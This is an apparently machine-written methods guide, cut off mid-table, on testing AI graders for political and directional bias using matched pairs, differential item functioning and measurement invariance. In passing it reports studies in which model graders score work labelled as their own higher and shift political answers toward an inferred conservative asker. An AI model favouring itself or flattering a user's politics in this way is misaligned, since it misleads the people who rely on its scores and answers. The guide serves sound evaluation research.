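# Testing AI graders for directional bias with matched pairs, differential item functioning and measurement invariance

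## AI graders and what it means to treat equal responses differently

An AI grader is a language model that assigns scores or verdicts to texts. The text, called the response, may be another model's answer, a student's essay or a post on a social network. Developers use graders mainly to save money. Expert human graders remain the gold standard (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*), but they are slow and expensive. Cheaper automatic methods, such as string matching, often fail when the same content is worded differently.

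A grader has a directional bias, or lean, if it scores equally good responses differently because of whom they concern or which side they take. For example, a grader leans if it repeatedly gives 8 out of 10 to an essay for a carbon tax and 7 to an equally well argued essay against it. Testing for a lean is difficult mostly because the tester has to hold quality constant before a difference in scores can show bias. Psychometrics, the science of testing people, has dealt with this problem in exams for decades, and its methods also work for AI graders with some changes.

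### How model grading works

A model-graded evaluation needs a response, a rubric that describes good work, and a prompt that presents both to the grader. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a service that the company is now retiring, contains a complete example. The prompt describes the model as an expert grader and assigns 1 to an exact match with a reference answer, 0.5 to a somewhat similar answer and 0 to anything else. Software fills in the reference answer and the response, the grader returns a number, and the software limits that number to the permitted range and compares it with a pass mark of 0.5. A reply without a number counts as 0. This rule could produce a directional bias by itself if a grader declines to score one side's responses more often, because the refusals enter the average as zeros.

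AI graders can score a single response from 1 to 10, choose the better of two responses, or rate a response against a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for each. Longer rubrics split quality into criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the rubrics in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, where each line has one criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a mark for met or not met. Each criterion works like a single exam question, which is why many psychometric methods apply.

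According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, model graders' output varies from run to run, and they need calibration against human graders before anyone can rely on their accuracy.

### Severity, random error and lean

A simple way to write down what goes into a score is

score = quality − severity + lean + random error.

Severity is how strict the grader is with all responses. The lean depends on the response's target (the person, party, country or company it is about or comes from) or on its valence (the side it takes). Random error changes each time the grader runs.

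AI graders can differ greatly in severity without anyone noticing. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest model averaged 189 points below the human scores and the most lenient averaged 30 points above them, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 models' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56. People usually pick a grader by its correlation with human scores, but this doesn't detect severity, because subtracting 100 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. Correlation may also miss a lean, which changes only some of the scores and may barely affect the overall correlation.

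Random error is the easiest of the three to reduce. In Sunkavalli's data, the variance between repeated gradings of the same essay by the same model was 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points. Between 38% and 100% of this noise, depending on the model, came from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. Averaging nine runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 14 points. But averaging doesn't change a grader's severity or lean, so the average of many runs from a leaning grader is very precise but still biased.

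In Sunkavalli's variance breakdown, differences between essays on the same prompt made up 57% of the total and grader severity made up 17%. Another 14% came from particular graders marking particular essays higher or lower than the grader's severity and the essay's general standing would predict. If one grader favored some kind of essay, the effect would be part of that 14%, but if all 12 favored it, the effect would appear as a difference between the essays.

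Severity and lean can also occur together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine models to rate social media comments for hatefulness and placed them on a scale built from human ratings. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, which is severity. All nine also flagged comments targeting Muslims more readily than their general strictness predicted, which looks like a lean. However, the scale relies on human judgment, so if the human raters were too lenient about those comments, a grader with no lean would show the same pattern.

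### The grader's bias and the graded model's bias

When an AI grader scores a language model's responses, either model may be biased. Suppose an evaluation asks a model to write essays for and against gun control, and the grader gives the essays in favor an average of 7.5 and the essays against an average of 6.5. The model may have written worse essays against gun control, or the grader may have marked down equally good ones. We can't tell which from the averages alone.

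*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, shows how much the grader alone can change a score. It compares HealthBench scores for one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, under different graders. OpenAI had published a score using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model scored 6.9 points higher than that with Gemma-4-31B as the grader, and 16.3 points higher with Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a part of the benchmark called Consensus, Gemma's scores were 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's, so a grader's severity can change with the criteria.

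The team responded by comparing models only under the same grader. This corrects for severity, because a constant difference cancels out when models are compared, but it does not correct for a lean. If the shared grader favours one side, every model that argues that side well scores too high, and the ranking of models is biased. The problem grows when the scores are used for training. In the reinforcement fine-tuning that OpenAI describes, the grader's score is the reward that the model is trained to increase, so a lean in the grader rewards the model for leaning the same way.

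### What equal treatment means

Psychometricians have a precise condition for fair measurement, called measurement invariance. In terms of grading it reads

P(score | quality, group) = P(score | quality).

The condition means that once you know the quality of a response, also knowing its group doesn't help you predict its score. Quality here is the construct, meaning whatever the score is supposed to measure, such as strength of argument. *Scale length does matter* states the condition for people who answer questionnaires. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* gives a more general version, due to the psychometrician Mellenbergh, in which any variable can take the place of group. The group can therefore be a property of a text.

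The condition covers the whole distribution of scores, not only the average. Suppose a set of responses all deserve a 6, and a grader gives every left-leaning one a 6 but gives the right-leaning ones a 4 half the time and an 8 half the time. Both groups average 6, but with a pass mark of 7, none of the left-leaning responses pass and half of the right-leaning ones do. This grader violates invariance even though its average score has no lean.

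Group averages can differ without violating measurement invariance, because the groups may really differ in the construct. Psychometricians call such a real difference impact. *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Methods for Factorial Invariance with Latent Distribution Heterogeneity* gives two contrasting examples. Mathematics students score higher than psychology students on a mathematics test because they know more mathematics. But if women more often miss a verbal analogy that mentions Joe Montana, an American football player, the cause may be that fewer of them know who he is, which has nothing to do with verbal ability.

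The same two situations in grading, with invented numbers and 100 responses on each side:

| | Left-leaning responses | Average | Right-leaning responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair grader | 80 strong (score 8), 20 weak (score 4) | 7.2 | 50 strong (score 8), 50 weak (score 4) | 6.0 |
| Leaning grader | 50 strong (score 8), 50 weak (score 4) | 6.0 | 75 strong (score 7), 25 weak (score 3) | 6.0 |

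A fair grader that gives strong responses 8 and weak ones 4, whichever way they lean, can still produce a 1.2-point gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning averages if one side has more strong responses. A biased grader that takes a point off every right-leaning response can produce equal averages if the right-leaning responses happen to be better. Comparing averages would therefore flag the fair grader and miss the biased one. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, recommend that testers "compare the comparable", which here means comparing the scores of left-leaning and right-leaning responses of equal quality.

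### Differential item functioning

Test publishers apply this idea one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers from two groups perform markedly differently on it despite being about equally able. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) defines the term this way and describes the practice at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test publisher. ETS matches people on their total test score and then compares the groups on each question. One of its standard statistics, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, came from medical research. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) sets out its use on test questions.

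The size of the effect has a natural unit. Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2024), in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, write the chance of a correct answer as

logit P = aθ + d + δ,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, θ is the person's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. The last term, δ, is zero for a reference group and is the DIF effect for any other group. For a rubric, read θ as the quality of the response and P as the chance that the grader marks a criterion as met.

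If δ is the same at every level of quality, the DIF is uniform. Suppose δ is −0.5 logits for right-leaning responses. At a quality where 50% of left-leaning responses meet the criterion, 38% of right-leaning responses do. At higher levels of quality, where 80% and 95% of left-leaning responses meet it, the figures for right-leaning responses are 71% and 92%. The same lean in logits therefore produces a gap of 12 percentage points in the middle of the scale but only 3 near the top, so it would look trivial in a test set made up entirely of excellent responses.

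Non-uniform DIF varies with response quality. For example, a grader might add a point to weak left-leaning responses and take a point off strong ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, so a test of only the average effect won't detect the bias.

Scale compression is easily mistaken for a non-uniform lean. A grader compresses the scale when, relative to human scores, it is harder on strong essays than on weak ones. Sunkavalli found this in all 11 graders compared on two of four sets of English essays. The pattern was absent on a third set and reversed on the fourth. A grader that only compresses the scale treats responses of equal quality alike, so it has no lean. But if one side's responses are better on average, the grader's scores will fall further below the human scores on that side, and a tester who subtracts human scores from grader scores will report a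 bias that does not exist.

DIF does not by itself show bias. Zieky gives the example of a nursing exam on which women find a question about breast cancer easier than equally skilled men do. If every nurse ought to know the answer, the question is fair despite the difference. Matching people by total score can also mislead. On a test with many algebra questions and few on geometry, people with equal totals are mostly equal in algebra, and the geometry questions may show DIF for that reason alone. The same problem can arise with a rubric. Suppose nine criteria concern argument and one concerns sources, and right-leaning responses cite fewer sources than other responses with the same total. The grader correctly gives them lower scores for sources, and that criterion shows DIF. Someone therefore has to read the responses to tell whether a difference in scores reflects bias.

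### From test-takers to texts

The roles translate as follows.

| In an exam | In AI grading |
|---|---|
| Test-taker | Response |
| Ability | Quality of the response |
| Test question (item) | Criterion |
| Group the test-taker belongs to | Target or valence of the response |
| Human examiner (rater) | Grader |

Sachdeva and Boudol use the same division into an object, the items that probe it and the raters who apply them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) instead uses variations of the grader's prompt as items, which suits a study of whether a grader is consistent, and leaves biases such as a preference for longer answers to later work with DIF. For a study of directional bias, criteria make better items because they can show where in the rubric the two sides' scores diverge.

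Differential item functioning does not map perfectly onto AI grading, mainly because exam groups consist of people, whose knowledge affects their answers. The Joe Montana question produces a difference because some test-takers know the name and others do not. An AI grader receives finished responses, which are grouped by target, and the target is part of the wording. If two responses are equal and their scores differ systematically, the cause must be the grader or the rubric as the grader applies it. This makes the problem closer to differential rater functioning, the psychometric term for human examiners being harder on some candidates than on others.

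Researchers can run experiments on AI graders that they can't run on students. A tester can replace one party's name with another's, leave the other words alone and send the text back to the grader, which in a fresh call has no memory of the first version. Exam researchers can't change a student's native language and have the same student retake the exam, so they mostly have to match different people after the fact. Experiments on graders can also be large. Sunkavalli captured 110,571 grading calls, including a complete grid of essays, graders and repetitions that no human panel could have supplied.

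A student's answers to forty questions are fairly separate pieces of evidence, but the marks on a ten-line rubric all come from one grader, often in a single call, so a general impression of the response can affect every line. Examiners call this halo. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each part of the rubric in a separate call, the median leftover correlation between parts fell from .31 to .16, so using a single call had caused much of that correlation. This is a problem for DIF because ETS matches on the total score. If a grader's lean lowers every criterion by the same amount, it lowers the total too, and the matched comparison shows no bias. Detecting such a lean requires an anchor, something known to be free of it.

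Human scores are an obvious way to decide which responses are equal, but a model can agree with people about quality and still differ from them in other ways. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared human and model graders of summaries and found that the two panels could agree on how good the summaries were but differ on which ones were hard to judge.

### Which method suits which data

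Matched pairs are the best choice for a tester who can write or edit the responses. The two responses in each pair are designed to be equal in quality, so the analysis needs only the difference within each pair. The method works for scores, pass/fail verdicts and choices between two responses, even with a single grader and a single overall score. Its weakness is that changing a name or reversing a position may also change the quality.

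Responses from real use rarely come in matched pairs. If the grader has scored them on several criteria, the tester can match responses on their scores for the rest of the rubric and check each criterion for differential item functioning (DIF), using Mantel-Haenszel or logistic regression. The tester can also fit a factor model to the whole rubric to test whether its criteria relate to the underlying quality in the same way on both sides. Both approaches need many responses per side and an anchor, meaning criteria assumed to be free of bias. With only one overall score per response and no outside measure of quality, no amount of unpaired data can separate impact (a real difference in quality between the sides) from lean (the grader's bias toward one side).

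When several graders have scored the same responses, a rater model can estimate each grader's severity and, separately, its lean toward each target. The model can recover only how the graders differ from one another from the scores alone. If all of them share a lean, the model will attribute it to the responses unless human scores or another outside standard anchor the scale.

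## Choosing what to vary: source labels, named targets and opposing positions

A tester who can edit responses can build three kinds of comparison. The tester can change only the text's stated author, change only the name of the party, country or group it is about, or write a second text that argues the opposite position.

Suppose an essay argues that Parliament should cap council rents because Labour-run councils raised them by 6% last year. To test for an effect of the author, the tester submits it once under a Labour member's name and once under a Conservative member's. The text is identical, so a score difference that persists over many runs can only come from the label. To test for an effect of the target, the tester changes "Labour-run" to "Conservative-run". Only one word differs, but the 6% figure may now be wrong, and a grader that checks facts would have good reason to lower the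 score. To test for an effect of the position, the tester needs an essay against the cap. That essay will use different reasons and evidence, so hardly any sentences will stay the same, and the tester has to rely on somebody's judgment that the two essays are equally good.

Comparing opposing positions gives the weakest control, but it is also closest to what people usually mean by political bias. A grader that isn't shown authors' names in use can't react to them there, however strongly it reacts to them in a test, but it can still give higher scores to essays that support rent caps. The choice of what to vary therefore depends on what the grader is shown in use. Source labels matter for a grader that moderates posts under politicians' names, and opposing positions matter for one that scores persuasive essays.

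### Source labels

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested source labels on four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model first wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, labor rights and Taiwan's sovereignty, 4,800 in total. All four models then rated every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

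When no author was named, average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer, although it was much lower on Taiwan. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings by 6.18 percentage points overall and by 24.43 points on international politics. The drop on international politics was 14.22 points for Grok 2 and 2.64 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.51 points was not statistically significant. The label had no visible effect on environmental topics, and it slightly raised DeepSeek's ratings on the war in Gaza.

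The models' written explanations suggest that this pattern arose because they marked down statements that did not fit the author's presumed views, rather than everything a Chinese person wrote. DeepSeek scored a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. Similarly, Grok 2 scored a statement for universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA".

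The study has two limits as evidence about grading. The model rated how far it agreed with the text, and a grader told to score the strength of an argument might rely less on the label. Also, when ratings without a label are already above 90%, a label can lower them much more than it can raise them, so the study could detect penalties much more easily than favors.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a later test of the idea that the fit between author and argument matters. It was preregistered, meaning that Loi published the plan before collecting the data. The design crosses two authors with two opposing texts. If a grader simply dislikes one author, the gap between the authors will be the same on both texts. If one text is better, both authors' scores will rise together. Only a grader whose reaction to the author depends on the argument will produce a gap that changes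 from text to text. These are the average ratings from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for two arguments about AI policy, attributed to an anti-war group and to a Republican student organization:

| | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.281 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The gap changes by about 0.30 between the texts. A tester who used only the civil-rights argument would have concluded that the label hardly matters, and one who used only the national-security argument would have reported a large bias against CODEPINK. Tests of source labels therefore need texts from both sides. Loi also found changes above 0.05 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but not on GPT-4o.

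Loi's design had no condition without an author, so it can't show whether CODEPINK lost points or College Republicans gained them. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) included such a condition in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b play 791 different citizens and judge 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, with each post shown without a name and under each of the three names. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal of the radical-right Vox lowered it by 0.19. About half of Abascal's penalty therefore comes from naming any politician, and the remaining 0.09 is directional.

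The same study shows that a label can be implausible even when the text is identical. For example, a post written on behalf of the government is plausible only under the name of Sánchez, the prime minister. A keyword search flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one name. In such pairs, a grader may react more to the mismatch than to the politician, so testers should report results for plausible and implausible labels separately, as Yeste and colleagues did.

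Labels that name an AI as the author also affect scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that ten models raised scores for work presented as their own and lowered them for work presented as another's, whoever had really produced it. A grader that compares competing models should therefore not see their names. More generally, if the author is irrelevant to the score, the simplest fix is to leave the author out. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests running an evaluation with and without the source to see whether it affects the result.

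### Named targets

Changing a name inside the text tests whether a grader is harder on one target than on another. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. Seven models then judged in six languages whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person named. A sentence such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should get the same answer for any X, but the models were more positive about left and centrist politicians and more negative about right and far-right ones. The pattern was stronger in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family.

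Most of the work in a study like this goes into finding sentences that stay true and grammatical when the name changes. The team dropped any that didn't, such as one containing "US President Donald Trump", and wrote male and female versions of the rest. They repeated the test with invented names that matched each politician's gender, birth year and country. The models' answers varied less with invented names, which suggests that much of the variation came from what the models had learned about the real people.

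Some swaps are grammatical but change what the text means to a reader. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gives the example "all Moroccans should go back to their country". Dutch people often hear this said about Turks too, but rarely about Germans, so the German version sounds odd and isn't an equivalent insult. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely each altered comment was, and kept only those at least as likely as the original. This removes the odd sentences but limits the test to groups that already attract similar comments.

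In the rent example, the tester could set the essay in an invented town, so that the 6% figure is no easier to check for one party than for the other. The tester could also remove the names and see whether the scores change. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, hid the countries' names from its two graders for some of the responses and found only a minor effect on scores. Hiding names works only if the rest of the text doesn't reveal the target.

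### Opposing positions

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that used opposing positions to examine reward models. A reward model is a grader that developers train on people's choices between responses. It outputs a single number, which another model then learns to increase. The team had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on one topic, and told it to keep the two statements as similar as possible in style and length. They then audited the statements for relevance and quality.

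All three publicly available reward models they tested gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was larger in larger models. The team also trained 12 reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing political content from the training data. Eleven of the 12 still scored the left-leaning statements higher.

The lean depended on the topic. For the publicly available models, the team's regression has a general gap of 0.516 reward points in favor of left-leaning statements, plus an adjustment for each topic. The climate change adjustment adds 0.855, for a total of about 1.37. The taxation adjustment subtracts 0.641, which puts right-leaning statements 0.125 ahead. On the death penalty, the lean reversed only in the models trained on truth, where right-leaning statements were about 0.15 ahead. A test that used only climate change or only taxation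 would have got the direction of the lean wrong on the other topic.

The reward models preferred the left-leaning statements, but these results do not show that the paired statements were equally good. GPT-3.5 may have written better statements for the left, and Fulay and colleagues warn that the prompts and the model that wrote the pairs may have introduced biases. On climate change, the left-leaning statement may also have been closer to the scientific evidence.

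Newer work suggests that "left lean" is too simple a description of reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to American opinion polls. The closest matches were with people from the South and people with less formal education, while groups at the political extremes matched less well. Two of the seven models, UltraRM and a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, were also among the three that Fulay tested, so models that favor left-leaning statements in one test can match a rather different part of the public in another.

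Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the values of ten leading reward models also differed depending on whether their base model was Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model rated variants of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one rated variants of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Two graders with the same base model may therefore share a lean, which would make one a poor check on the other. Neither study repeats Fulay's comparison on newer models, and many graders today are general-purpose models with a written rubric, so the 2024 figures are weak evidence of how a current grader leans.

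Testers who write opposing texts should match tone as well as length. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) studied 1,265 news articles and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned to label articles as left, center or right. The model's labels shifted with how positive an article was about certain topics, while human experts' labels showed no significant shift. The effects were small, at most a few hundredths of a category across the full set of articles. Still, if a tester paired an angry essay against a rent cap with a hopeful one in favor, they couldn't tell whether a difference in grades came from tone or position.

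### When a score difference is justified

Some differences in score are correct, and a test that counts them as bias will flag good graders.

One position may rest on a false claim. If the essay against the rent cap falsely says that every city with a cap has stopped building homes, it should score lower under a rubric that rewards accuracy. The tester can give both essays the same list of facts and allow no others, or choose disputes that are mostly about values. The tester can also make accuracy a separate criterion, score it in a separate call so that it doesn't affect the rest, and test for a lean on the other criteria. Dropping every topic where the facts favor one side would make the pairs cleaner, but it would also remove climate change, where Fulay found one of the largest gaps.

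The same insult may harm one target more than another. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Neither sentence is toxic, so the difference is an error. But "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a fair classifier should score them differently. The team called such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and expected them to be rarer among harmless comments than among toxic ones, so they concentrated on comments that human raters had found harmless. Testers of hate-speech graders can do the same, or ask people from the groups concerned which pairs are equivalent.

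Changing the country named in a text can change whether the text is true. An essay that praises Denmark's free press becomes false when the country is North Korea. This makes rankings of countries hard to interpret. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of 16 models, reports bias scores from +0.62 for Sweden to −1.26 for North Korea. The gap is a bias if the sentence is a plain report that would be equally true of both countries, but different scores may be appropriate if the sentence makes a claim about elections or prisons and the grader uses its knowledge of the two countries.

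Who wrote a text can also be a legitimate consideration. Loi argues that when readers can't check a claim themselves, it is reasonable to consider who makes it and what they stand to lose by doing so. An argument for a carbon tax is a different kind of evidence coming from a conservative institute than from an environmental group, even though the reasoning is equally strong. A rubric may therefore use the source to score credibility but should not use it to score strength of argument. Loi is concerned that models mix the two without making this clear.

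In all four cases, the answer depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Before running the test, the tester should ask, for each pair, whether a careful human following the rubric would have any reason to score the two responses differently.

### Testing without an agreed definition of neutrality

Some researchers doubt that it is meaningful to measure political bias. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, point out that bias in statistics means a difference from the truth, so political bias should mean a difference from neutrality. They argue that political bias has no good definition because political neutrality has none, and they prefer to describe which positions a model expresses. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a moderate view is itself a political position,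 and that taking no position tends to help the stronger side.

These are serious objections to calling a model neutral, but a test of a grader needs much less. It needs only a rule for what must not affect the score, such as "changing the party's name must not change the score for strength of argument by more than 0.2 points". Garg and colleagues wrote this kind of rule as

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier's output, x is a text, x′ is the same text with the group changed, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Nothing in the rule requires a neutral point on the political spectrum. Fisher and colleagues also think that partial forms of neutrality are worth pursuing, and one of the eight they propose is similar: a system should respond in about the same way to the same input whatever information comes with it.

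The choice of rule can still be political. Someone who believes there are no good arguments against rent caps will not accept that the two essays deserve equal scores, and no statistical method can settle that disagreement. A tester can publish the rule and the pairs, and ask people from both sides for objections before anyone has seen the scores. The results then show whether the grader followed that rule, and readers can judge the rule for themselves.

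### Writing the hypothesis down

The tester should write the hypothesis down before collecting scores, because there are many ways to find a lean afterwards. If the grader has no lean and the tester runs independent tests on 15 topics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 54% chance that at least one topic will look "significant". The hypothesis should state the construct, the groups, the direction and the smallest difference that matters.

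The construct's definition should cover both what the score includes and what it excludes. "Quality" is too vague because it could cover accuracy, tone or agreement with the grader's own answer. "Strength of argument, taking the stated facts as true" is much better.

The groups need a definition that another person could apply to a new response. "Left" and "right" are poor labels on issues that split each side internally, so it helps to list the topics and state which position on each counts as left. Researchers should also state whether the hypothesis concerns the average over topics or each topic separately. Aldahoul and colleagues found that many of the 43 models they studied looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on different topics canceled out, and a grader's leans could cancel in the same way.

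The tester sets the direction by fixing which score to subtract from which and, if there is good reason to expect a particular sign, predicting it. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a study of author labels, does this well. One of its hypotheses is that a grader's score for text under its own developer's label, minus the average score under two rival labels, will be positive. But predictions about graders often fail. In that paper's first study, Claude on average scored texts higher under rivals' labels, while Google's model scored them lower. Unless earlier results for the same grader point one way, a test that can detect a lean in either direction is safer.

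The smallest difference that matters should depend on the decision the scores will inform. Suppose a developer uses the grader to compare a model's left-leaning and right-leaning essays, and investigates any gap of 0.5 points or more on a 10-point scale. A grader that favors one side by 0.5 points would trigger an investigation of an even-handed model. A lean of 0.2 could turn a real gap of 0.3 into a measured gap of 0.5, so the developer might decide that leans of 0.2 or more matter.

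The full hypothesis for the essays on rent caps and similar issues could read: "On 20 listed economic issues, with the same facts given to both sides, the grader's average score for strength of argument differs between left-leaning and right-leaning essays by at least 0.2 points out of 10, in either direction." The prompt should leave out the tester's politics, because *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models' answers to political questions moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican.

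Fixing the smallest difference that matters in advance also lets the tester check whether any lean is negligible. Finding no significant lean is not enough, because the test may have been too small to detect one. But if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.2 and +0.2, any lean on these essays is probably too small to affect the decision.

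## Building pairs and controls that make the result believable

The hypothesis is about essays of equal quality, so the tester now has to produce such essays and show that they are equal. Nearly all of this work happens before the grader scores anything.

### Writing the texts

Real responses resemble what the grader will score in use, but they rarely come in matched pairs. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 models divide aid money among people who ask for help. Real appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe differ in length, complexity and urgency, and editing them to match would have put the editor's style into them anyway. Lukk therefore wrote 75 templates by hand, using about 1.29 million real campaigns as a guide to typical lengths and hardships. Writing by hand also kept the biases of language models out of the test material, but it gave every text the same author. For political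 essays, it is better to recruit writers from both sides and have each write both essays in a pair, so that a weak writer weakens both.

A language model can write the essays more cheaply, but it may argue one side better than the other, which may have affected Fulay's results. A tester who has two or three models write pairs can at least check whether the gap depends on which model wrote the pair.

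When only a name or label changes, a script should make the swap, and the tester should then compare the two versions to confirm that nothing else changed. Essays that argue opposing positions should follow a shared plan. For the rent-cap essays, this might be one paragraph on tenants, one on new construction and one on the council's budget, with the same six facts available to both sides.

### Checking the texts

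Length is the easiest thing to match. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) accepted a pair only if the two responses differed in length by at most 20 words and at most 25%. Matching length matters for AI graders because padding affects their judgments. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias toward padded responses was 0.547 for the smallest grader and still about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

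Next, someone checks every factual claim against the shared list and compares the tone and fluency of the two essays. Unmatched pairs are an old problem in this field. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues examined four well-known sets of paired sentences for measuring stereotypes. Among many other faults, they found pairs that differed in more than the group named.

The tester also has to read the texts, because statistics can miss even glaring faults. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had three graders choose between a true and a false answer about a passage. One of them, GLM-5.2, picked the true answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap first appeared with 50 Turkish items and was still there with 500. DeepSeek had written the false Turkish answers. When Ballı had Gemini write them instead,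 GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, so GLM seemed to have trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular.

All of this came from a programming error. The program cut DeepSeek's answers off after five tokens (words or pieces of words) because it used the same length limit for writing answers as for the graders' one-letter verdicts. When Ballı read the false answers, 81% were just the beginning of a phrase such as "of course", and 12% were copies of the true answer, which made those questions impossible to answer. After Ballı raised the limit, GLM picked the true answer every time.

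The larger sample and the controlled experiment only made the false result more convincing, because both used the damaged texts. Something similar could easily happen in a political test. If the writing model reaches its length limit more often on one side's essays, the grader will rightly score the unfinished essays lower, and the tester will wrongly report that the grader has a political lean.

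Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 texts from each condition before calculating anything. If a share p of the texts is faulty, the number needed for a probability C of seeing at least one faulty text is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty text, a checker needs to read 13 texts if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. A set of 100 pairs is small enough to read in full. Scripted swaps are much easier to check. Ballı had a script change one number in each of 50 sentences and deliberately made it fail at random. A simple comparison of the sentences before and after caught all 20 failures.

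### Blind ratings from both sides

People then use the grader's rubric to rate how strong each essay's argument is. Equal numbers of raters should come from each political side, because people tend to find arguments for their own side stronger. Raters shouldn't see the grader's scores or know the hypothesis, and ideally each rater sees only one essay from any pair.

Suppose left-leaning raters give the essay for the rent cap 7.4 and the essay against it 6.8, a gap of 0.6 in favor of the cap, while right-leaning raters give them 6.7 and 7.1, a gap of 0.4 against it. Weighting the two groups equally leaves a gap of 0.1 in favor of the cap, so the pair looks well matched even though neither group rates the essays as equal. A tester who used only left-leaning raters would have strengthened the essay against the cap until it was too strong.

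The tester can use ratings like these to find pairs that clearly fail and to check that the set as a whole favors neither side, but not to establish that any single pair is equal to within 0.2 points. If 20 people judge a pair and their individual gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the average gap is 1.5/√20, or about 0.34. For the average over 100 pairs, it falls to about 0.03 if the errors are independent.

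When a pair fails, either the writer revises it and new raters check it, or the tester drops it. The tester should record how many pairs failed and which side's essay was weaker in each. The tester must not use the grader's scores to decide which pairs to revise or drop, because dropping pairs with surprising scores can hide a bias or make an unbiased grader look biased.

### Presentation order and freezing the set

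If the grader sees both essays in one call, it may favor whichever comes first or second. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses were swapped, so the tester should submit every pair in both orders. If the grader scores each essay in a separate call, the tester should still mix the calls for the two sides, in case the provider changes the model partway through.

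The tester then freezes the set. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) generated 1,520 responses before any grading began and didn't replace or remove any afterwards. The tester also needs to freeze the grader. Usami and colleagues treat a grader as a different one, which needs its own test, if there is a change to the model version, prompt template, rubric, sampling settings, serving software or the code that reads the verdicts.

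### Four controls

Even well-matched pairs can mislead, so the test needs controls:

| Control | What the tester does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
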